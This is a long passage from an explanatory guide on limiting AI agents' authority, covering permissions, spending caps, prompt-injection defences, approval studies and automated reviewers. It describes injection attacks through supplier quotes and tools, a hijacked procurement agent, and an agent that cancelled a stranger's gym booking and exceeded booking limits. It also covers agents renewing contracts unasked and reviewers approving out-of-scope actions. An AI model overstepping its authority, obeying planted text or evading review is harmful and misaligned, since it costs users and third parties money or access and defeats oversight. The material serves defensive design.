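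Letting an agent rank quotes alone is risky, even though the task seems to involve only reading. If a supplier has planted text in its quote to manipulate the ranking, a buyer who sees only the ranking will approve the wrong order in good faith. The agent therefore needs to give the buyer the original quotes along with its ranking. IMDA also warns of agents that select vendors unfairly. A single ranking would not reveal this, so someone should compare rankings over a few months.

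Drafting sales emails belongs in the least restricted class only if the agent has no way to send data out. An agent that can read the customer database and has unrestricted web access could leak customer names by including them in the web addresses it requests, even if it can't send email.

Bank details are on the forbidden list because of a well-known fraud in which someone poses as a supplier and writes to the firm asking it to pay a new account. An approver reviewing the agent's proposal sees the same forged letter that misled the agent. The useful check is to call the supplier on a number the firm already holds, and once a person has done that, the agent has little left to do.

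Firms disagree about whether agents should deploy software. Dayos, an automation company whose case study appears in IMDA's framework, sorts IT requests by the severity of an error, its reversibility and whether human review is realistic. It bars its agent from production deployments. Requiring human approval is a reasonable alternative where the firm can quickly restore the previous version and the approver can judge the change. A deployment that also alters stored data counts as a separate action, because restoring the old code won't restore the old data.

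An agent widening its own access differs from the other actions in the table because approving it once would change the possible loss from all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say firms should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

Some actions that an agent may normally take without approval should require it when they look unusual. IMDA suggests requiring approval when, for example, an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Likewise, a purchasing agent that may reorder 2,000 cartons as long as it reports the order should have to ask before it orders 20,000.

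### The gym-booking incident

Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, was using OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out everyday tasks, to book popular gym classes. His harmless request led to a stranger losing a place in a class. The case made news in August 2026 but happened in April, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprinted BBC report.

The agent found a way to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird, who was fourth on a waiting list, then asked whether it could move him up. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent replied that it had tested a cancellation on the person in first place and that "it actually went through", which moved Bird up to third.

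In The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent's user asked it to put the stranger back, but it couldn't. The gym's software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, but it did check who was joining a waiting list. Only the person removed could rejoin, and only at the back, and apparently nobody told them.

The story rests on Bird's own account. He works in the AI business, has deleted his blog post about the incident and declined to speak to the BBC. Reports also conflict on the order of events. The Next Web places the cancellation before Bird's question about the waiting list, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) places it afterwards. Still, the behaviour is plausible. When the security firm Aikido gave the same model and software a similar task on a mock booking system, the agent broke the booking limit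 in nine of ten runs and cancelled another user's reservation in two, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw*.

The task of booking a gym class would pass all five questions, since the loss is small and the user can cancel, but cancelling somebody else's reservation fails nearly all of them. The agent called the cancellation a test, but testing a cancellation on a live system cancels the reservation. Bird could not have put that action on a list because he didn't know it was possible, so unlisted actions need a strict default.

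A firm could have the same problem if it asked a purchasing agent for an earlier slot on a carrier's booking site. The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted by The Next Web, blamed the request, because Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature offered. That suggests that if the ordinary website offers no way to do something, a member of staff should contact the site's owner. In a notice about the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that people review and approve agents' actions, particularly where other users or third-party services may be involved.

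### Low-risk tasks or wider delegation

In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the other four countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They argue that, until security practices and testing methods mature, firms should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

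Read literally, the low-risk limit would rule out an agent that issues purchase orders or deploys code, even with a person approving each action. But in the same guidance, the agencies tell firms to require human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies don't reconcile the two. The most workable reading is that the limit applies only to what an agent does alone.

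One reason to let agents do more alone is the number of actions they take. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow "impractical at scale", and people who approve hundreds of harmless actions stop reading them carefully. Delays also do harm. For example, customers keep paying tax twice while a corrected invoice page waits for approval.

Dayos reports that its agent handles 60% of internal IT requests without an engineer, diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act, and leaves the remaining 10% to people. The company sells the platform the agent runs on, and its case study gives no error rates. Dayos also reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but that came from retiring an older ticketing product, so it is little help in deciding how much freedom the agent should have.

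Dayos's placement of password resets and access requests also looks doubtful. It puts them in its freest tier, for actions it considers fully reversible. The employee who made the request confirms the result, and a reviewer later audits a sample. If an impostor made the request, that confirmation is worthless, and a reviewer who catches the problem can withdraw the access but can't recover data the impostor has already copied.

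Even so, Dayos shows that a firm can hand most of the work to agents while keeping most of the serious risk with people, which is fairly close to what the Five Eyes agencies recommend. They disagree mainly about actions of moderate risk, such as small purchase orders. For a new agent, the agencies' caution is the better starting point, since a firm can relax a rule more easily than it can recover from a bad order. The agencies accept that a firm may give an agent more freedom in stages as it learns how the agent behaves.

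### Evidence for giving an agent more freedom

The most direct evidence that an agent can do a task alone is its record of doing that task under supervision. Suppose a buyer has carefully checked 300 of the agent's requests for quotes and found no errors. If the true error rate were 1% and errors were independent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The true rate is therefore probably below 1%. More generally, *n* trials without an error make an error rate above about 3/*n* unlikely.

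Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how much each error costs. If a faulty request costs £50, a 1% error rate costs an average of 50p per request, which is less than the cost of the buyer's time to check it. If a faulty purchase order costs £5,000, the same rate costs an average of £50 per order, so checking orders is worthwhile even if the buyer catches only half of the errors.

Small trials can miss even frequent failures. If the agent in Aikido's test cancels someone's reservation in two runs out of ten on average, a firm that ran it five times would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no cancellations.

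A long clean record can also mislead, because it counts only if the approver was really checking. It shows little about how the agent handles planted text, since a dishonest supplier may wait for a large order before trying it, so the firm has to stage such attacks itself. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, which is a reason to give more weight to supervised live work than to a demonstration. If the firm changes the model, the instructions or the tools, much of the old record no longer applies.

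The firm can often loosen its control over an action sooner by changing the answers to the five questions. If a supplier agrees in writing that the firm may cancel any order within 24 hours, and a buyer reads the day's orders every afternoon, the agent can place small reorders with that supplier without prior approval and report them afterward. The agent's errors now cost less, even though it is no more reliable than before.

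A firm should need much less evidence to restrict an agent than to give it more freedom. One order to the wrong supplier is enough reason to require approval for all orders again while the firm finds out what happened.

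## Setting an agent's permissions and spending limits

A firm might let its purchasing agent request quotes without approval but require approval before it orders. That rule works reliably only if the firm's systems block unapproved orders. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the data, tools and rights that its current task needs. To apply it, the firm's systems have to identify which agent is acting, for whom and on what task.

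### Identity and ownership

Giving an agent its own account in a purchasing system avoids the problems of sharing a buyer's login. Sharing a login is the quickest way to connect the agent, but the agent can then do everything the buyer can, the logs record its actions under the buyer's name, and the firm can't shut it out without shutting out the buyer too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend issuing each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. They also advise regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, which should reveal any left running after a pilot project.

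Each agent also needs an owner. IMDA would accept a person, a department or a supervising agent. A named person is the safest choice, because a firm can't hold software responsible, and in a department everyone may assume that a colleague is monitoring the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends an inventory that lists each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.

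IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a buyer who may spend $5,000 shouldn't set up an agent that can spend $20,000. The rule is harder to apply when one agent serves many people. If an office assistant agent can read every department's files, a junior employee could ask it for figures they aren't allowed to see. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested a property developer's assistant for this fault. Knovel used seven user accounts to check, across four business areas, whether users could get only the information they were allowed to see.

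### Credentials that expire with the task

A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or authority, such as a password or an access token. A thief who copies a credential that never expires can act as the agent until somebody notices. The risk grows if several agents share the credential.

In a safer arrangement described by OpenAI, the firm's identity system issues a token when someone assigns a task. The token records who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the task allows. The agent's software exchanges it for narrower credentials, each valid briefly and for one purpose. For the carton order, one credential might let the agent open last year's order and another might let it send requests to three suppliers, and both would expire that evening. The software should keep credentials out of the text the model reads, so that planted text can't make the model repeat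 them.

Limiting a credential to a task can also stop payments that a spending limit would allow. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that the firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The firm permits payments to that vendor and the amount is within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A credential that covers only a list of approved invoices would block the renewal.

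### Separate rights for reading, drafting, sending and paying

Connecting an agent to an email account often lets it read, draft, send and delete messages. A purchasing agent that compares quotes needs permission only to read them and draft an order. The firm can let a second account send orders and a third make payments, just as many firms already stop the employee who orders goods from also approving the invoice.

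Each permission can be narrowed further. The agent may be allowed to read this year's packaging quotes but not the whole contract archive, and to message approved suppliers but not other addresses it finds. Read access deserves as much care as permission to send messages. OpenAI points out that even when outgoing messages require approval, an agent with access to a confidential file might still disclose its contents through another permitted route.

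Software updates can widen these rights without anyone deciding to. For example, a connector that can only read data may gain the ability to change it in the next version. OpenAI recommends blocking new functions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

### A check at every call

Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that works this way. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on its old permissions. The attacker can then use account-management functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

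A check at every tool call would confirm that the agent is still on the register, that the task is still open, and that the task covers this action, recipient and amount. OpenAI advises placing such checks close to the effect they limit, so that the payment system enforces payment limits. If only the agent's own software enforces them, the agent may find another way to pay, such as through a supplier's website.

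How well a check stops attacks depends heavily on its details. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four kinds of check against 33 working attack variants. A list of permitted tools let through 27 of them, simple checks on the content of each call let through 18, more careful content checks let through 6, and a check that tied each call to the user's task let through only one. Simple checks can fail in mundane ways, as when a rule that accepts any address ending in "acme.com" also accepts one at "notacme.com".

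Permissions and spending limits don't work if the agent can change them. The Five Eyes agencies' ban on agents modifying their own privileges therefore has to cover indirect changes too. An agent might start a second agent with wider rights, so the agencies also want any delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. A purchasing agent that can edit the supplier database might move a supplier into a category with a higher limit. The firm should keep the limits, and the records they depend on, in systems the agent can't edit.

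### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

The Five Eyes agencies illustrate the risk of skipping these steps with a scenario in which a procurement agent is hijacked. The agent handles procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output and trust its actions.

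An attacker who controls a minor tool in the workflow can use carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do. The logs look normal, so the organisation takes longer to discover the attack.

Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attacker doesn't need a password for the payment system because the agent already has access. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The insider has no right to delete the logs, but the agent's permissions allow it, so the agent deletes them.

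The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, treats language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre advises firms to reduce the risk of prompt injection and the damage it could do, because they can't count on a complete fix. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

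Separating the right to write to vendors from the right to approve payments would have stopped the procurement attack most directly. An agent that does the first doesn't need the second, and without it, an attacker who controlled the agent could have sent misleading emails but not moved money. A check at every call would have worked only if it included the request's origin, because the procurement agent had permission to approve payments. Short-lived credentials would have given the attacker less time. A separate identity for the compromised tool might not have prevented anything, but it would have helped investigators trace the requests.

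### Spending limits that add up

A limit on each order does little to limit total spending. If an agent may spend $500 per order and can place 400 orders a day, the firm could lose $200,000 in a day. If nobody reviews the orders for a week, it could lose $1.4 million.

Splitting an order also defeats a single threshold. An agent that needs $2,000 worth of cartons can place four orders of $500. It may have no intention of evading the rule: an overeager agent could simply treat the rejection of a $2,000 order as a problem to solve, or a supplier might helpfully suggest four invoices. Limits on running totals make this much harder, as in this example for a small purchasing budget:

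| Limit | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per order | One large order | Many small orders |
| $3,000 per day | Hundreds of orders in a day | The same total every day |
| $1,000 per supplier per week | Splitting an order with one supplier | Splitting it among several suppliers |
| $1,500 per category per week | Splitting it among several suppliers | Filing goods under the wrong category |

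With these limits, the supplier cap blocks the third of the four carton orders. If the agent spreads the orders among four suppliers, the category cap blocks the last one. An agent that buys in three such categories can spend at most $4,500 a week.

These totals hold only if the purchasing system counts spending correctly. It should count an order when the agent places it, since the invoice may arrive a month later. It should also reserve the money before sending the order, or two simultaneous orders could both pass when the budget covers only one. Agents that share a budget need a shared cap, because ten agents with separate daily limits of $3,000 can spend $30,000 a day. A subscription should count at its full committed cost, so $400 a month for three years counts as $14,400.

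For recurring payments, the firm can often predict the total and set the ceiling just above it. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a company that sells data-privacy technology. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital authorisation that sets out which employee records the agent may use, limits for each kind of expense claim, and a maximum for the combined bank transfer, equal to the total base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation, and the agent never sees salaries or account numbers. Terminal 3's case study doesn't report how often the checks caught an error.

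A spending cap wouldn't flag a payment of the correct amount to the wrong person, so it can't replace the rule that only people may change suppliers' bank details.

### What a payment record can prove

When an agent buys something its user didn't want, the companies involved may be unable to settle the dispute even if each has accurate records. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

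An agent told only to search a shop can often buy from it too, because the user once gave it lasting access. The access token still works weeks later, and the retailer receives that valid token without seeing the user's current instruction.

Google's AP2, a set of technical rules for payments by agents, addresses part of the problem. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses digitally signed authorisations called mandates. A Checkout Mandate records what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate authorises the payment. In the process that Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* describes, the agent sends the signed Payment Mandate for verification and receives a payment credential. It passes this credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which starts the payment after confirming that the purchase matches the checkout it created. The record also includes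 receipts for the checkout and the payment.

If the user won't be present, they sign mandates in advance that set conditions, such as acceptable merchants and items, instead of describing a finished purchase. PayPal, using AP2's earlier names for the mandates, also lists budgets, product categories and timing as possible conditions. For a firm, this has an advantage over a private spending cap, because a supplier that receives the conditions knows the agent's limits.

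But a signed mandate can't prove that the user wanted the purchase. Suppose a buyer authorises up to $2,000 of cartons from three suppliers but forgets to specify the size, and the agent buys cartons that are too small. Every record will still show a valid order. Or suppose the agent's software turns "find a shirt" into permission to buy one, and the user signs without noticing. AP2's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish liability, so someone must still decide who bears the loss.

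Luitel suggests translating each request into specific limits that the user approves before the agent starts. For the shirt, the agent could search for fifteen minutes but couldn't buy anything or pass authority to buy to another agent. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would direct the US standards institute NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying such delegation. Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require records linking the user's request to the final charge across every company involved.

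### Keeping planted text away from the power to act

Permissions and spending limits reduce the damage from prompt injection. Firms can also try to make the model ignore planted instructions, but determined attackers often defeat such defences. Nasr and colleagues, cited by Aljumaily and colleagues, bypassed twelve recent defences, most with success rates above 90%. It is safer to design the agent so that a successful injection has little effect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets the standard that, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

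Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a simple test. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

An agent that needs to read untrusted content, access sensitive systems and communicate outside the firm shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval. A sales agent that reads prospects' replies, searches the customer database and sends emails does all three. The firm could have it write drafts for a person to send, or remove its access to the database and other sensitive systems. It could also restrict the agent to messages from trusted senders, though that would be of little use in sales.

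The rule is a good first check on a proposed agent, but Meta says it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or less serious effects of injection, such as false information in an answer. For example, an agent that can read quotes and internal prices but can't send anything satisfies the rule, but a supplier could still corrupt its ranking of the quotes with planted text.

The firm also has to withdraw the agent's tools early enough to prevent leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent under attack with an identical one that never obeys instructions planted in the text it reads. Dongol proved that if the system withdraws every tool an injection could use when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them, the attack reveals nothing that the second agent's normal work wouldn't reveal. If the system waits until the agent has also read a secret,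 an injection can make the agent send the secret out before the tools are withdrawn. The proof covers leaks, not other harmful actions. It assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that a trusted planner fixed the agent's steps beforehand, whereas many business agents choose their steps as they go.

This protection also prevents an agent from replying to an email after reading it. A person can restore that ability by approving a reply, but they must approve the exact message. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, which gives the agent permission to send one email. Planted text makes the agent use that permission to send an email containing her private data instead, and the system then blocks her real reply because the permission has already been used.

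A design called CaMeL lets an agent keep working after it reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it uses two language models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before each tool call.

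For the carton order, the program might extract a price and delivery date from each quote, pick the cheapest that arrives by the 20th, and draft an order. A line hidden in a quote can't add a step that emails the firm's maximum price to the supplier, because the planning model never reads the quote. The hidden line could still make the second model report a false price, so the buyer should see the original quote. CaMeL also solved fewer tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test, than an undefended system did (77% compared with 84%), according to Aljumaily and colleagues.

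The protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which each agent used CaMeL. One agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinating agent summarised the results, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its instructions to the third agent, which treated the planted instruction as a trusted request and sent the data out.

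The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. Across five models, with 949 attack attempts on each, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate channels. On a separate set of workplace tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

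A simpler split between a reading agent and an acting agent may give much of the benefit. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports a test on OpenClaw, the program from the gym-booking incident, using 649 attacks that had all worked against a single agent. Giving the two agents separate tools cut the success rate to 0.31% (two attacks). Making them communicate in a fixed data format, which strips out persuasive wording, cut it to 14.18% on its own, and the two measures together cut it to zero. New attacks designed for the divided system might succeed more often.

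Defences inside the model still have some value. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 156 attack episodes per defence on each of two small open models. An external check that tied calls to the user's task let through 1.3% of attacks on the first model and 7.7% on the second. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector let through 12% on the first model and none on the second. However, the attacks didn't adapt to the defences, and detectors tend to look best against attacks of that kind.

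### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs compared how well the coding products Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, resisted prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per configuration, and didn't show Anthropic the scenarios beforehand. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

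| Model | Product and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Claude Code with an automated reviewer | 0% for each model |
| Latest Claude models | Claude Code without added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with an automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks each action, appears to have helped Codex considerably. It is hard to tell from the results how much Claude Code's reviewer adds, because almost no attacks on Claude Code worked even without it.

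There were zero successes in 720 attempts, but ten runs of one scenario aren't independent. If each scenario counts only once, the result makes a true rate above about 4% unlikely. If all 720 attempts were independent, that threshold would be about 0.4%.

The comparison between companies needs caution too. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so none of the tested models faced attacks tailored to it. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

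A firm can't assume that its purchasing agent would match any of these figures, but it can use them to judge its spending limits. If the agent obeyed planted text 5.83% of the time, a dishonest supplier who sent fifty quotes containing such text could expect about three to work. The $1,000 weekly supplier cap would limit the firm's losses on orders from that supplier to $1,000 that week.

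## Making human approval work

Spending caps and narrow permissions limit what an agent can do alone. Larger orders, customer promises and deployments still need a person's approval. This step helps only if the person rejects bad requests, and people who review an agent's actions one at a time reject surprisingly few of them.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused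 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline in attention among people who approve many mostly harmless actions is called approval fatigue.

The automated reviewer also blocked nearly all the commands the testers refused. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Adding a tester after the automated reviewer would therefore have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

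The study's testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells, and it didn't report how many harmless commands either side refused in this test. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The gap is wide enough that these flaws probably don't reverse it. But the study covered only programming, so it doesn't show that a head of purchasing who reviews four orders a day would also catch only 13.6% of the bad ones.

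Figures from real use are consistent with this. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were harmful. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which is more informative. Some of them no doubt just prefer another method, but they must at least have read the plan. Users also turn off prompts that annoy them, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting in a mode that skips permission prompts.

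Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would change if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode.

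Reviewing an agent's code carefully doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none), even after the researchers allowed for how much each developer used agents. The survey can't show why, and its sample wasn't representative, but it offers no evidence that a security briefing would fix careless approval.

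Developers who made a habit of inspecting diffs, which are line-by-line comparisons of a file's old and new versions, less often approved four kinds of risky action without close scrutiny. These included destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

### Approval of purchases and messages

Evidence from outside programming is limited. No published study appears to have measured how professional buyers or salespeople approve an agent's real actions. The closest evidence comes from experiments with members of the public.

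In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still approved 40% of those seven. They were much more lenient with actions that looked helpful. For example, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, compared with 32% for a $25 lounge pass.

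A second group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved actions one by one. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

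Yan couldn't establish why the rule-writers were more lenient, and no real money was at stake. But the experiment does show a weakness of "ask" as a cautious middle setting, because it only postpones the decision to a moment when people tend to say yes. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate ones, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Participants couldn't have known that in advance, but a firm often can. If its purchasing agent has no reason to read staff messages, the firm should forbid that outright instead of leaving the decision to an approver.

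Participants felt about equally in control whichever system they used, so an approver's confidence is a poor guide to whether a gate works.

### How an automated reviewer decides

Claude Code skips the automated reviewer when the agent reads files or edits them inside the project folder. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because planted text usually arrives in them. Without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

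The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, a second stage examines the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. The reviewer works from more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending internal data outside or switching off logs. It also judges whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as authorisation. Firms can edit the rules, the exceptions and the list of systems the reviewer trusts.

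When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Reviewers make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions they let through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions they block. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the first stage of its review, used alone, blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, which it treated as harmless, and missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Because the test had only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Those 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

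When harmful actions are rare, these rates mean that most blocks are false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten are harmful. With both stages, the reviewer catches about eight of the ten and blocks about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks are false alarms. That's tolerable if the agent only has to retry once after each false alarm. The first stage alone would catch about nine harmful actions but also block roughly 850 harmless ones.

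A person who refused 13.6% of harmful actions would have to read all 10,000 requests to catch one or two of the ten harmful ones. It would be much more useful for that person to read the 48 actions that the automated reviewer blocked, because one in six of those is harmful. The two harmful actions that the automated reviewer missed would still go through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" had asked for a tidier pull request but hadn't approved a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of changes. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

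It had more success against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting, the reviewer missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%, across the shared attacks and a set that Anthropic never saw.

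### The case against a model as reviewer

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't work. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would still have run, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's results on prompt injection. He doubts any automated reviewer could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a program that steals data. The agent's command looks like ordinary setup. Willison would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

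An independent test in November 2026 gave critics stronger evidence. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files, and recorded whether each product's automated reviewer approved or blocked the agent's actions. When an agent went beyond what the user was entitled to change, the reviewers approved the action in 13 of 24 cases in Claude Code, 28 of 35 in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 78 of 84 in OpenAI's Codex. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate actions. The test found no good statistical evidence that the reviewers could tell legitimate actions from unauthorized ones.

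Using a stronger model didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the product treats a missing answer as a block.

The main reply is that the reviewers didn't know the rules. The tasks came from a benchmark that deliberately leaves permissions vague, and 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a restriction that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that colleagues' files were off limits. A human reviewer who saw only that request could easily have made the same mistake.

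Yang and colleagues then added to each request a short statement of which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false-alarm rates fell to 2–3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with these statements, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The statements were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a firm's own rules seldom are. Even so, writing down the limits helped far more than using a stronger model.

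Some errors occurred even when the rules were clear. Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and it approved 16 of them, usually because the effects looked small or reversible. A firm that configures such a reviewer should have it block any action that lacks authorisation, whatever its risk rating.

Anthropic also defends the reviewer by arguing that people do worse in practice. This is persuasive for the hundreds of routine prompts in a coding session, but much less so for a few expensive decisions. Anthropic doesn't apply the argument to those decisions. It says the reviewer is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

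There is little evidence on how well automated reviewers handle business decisions. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model screened the 18 actions first. It referred all seven overreaching actions and three legitimate ones to the participants, who approved the overreaching ones 46% of the time. One scripted day can't establish the model's accuracy or show whether a model could tell a good supply contract from a bad one, but the human check was clearly the weaker one here. For now, an automated reviewer is best suited to routine actions with clear written limits. Enforced permissions can block actions nobody should approve, and people can concentrate on the few decisions where a mistake is expensive.

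### When a gate is worth its cost

An approval gate is worthwhile when

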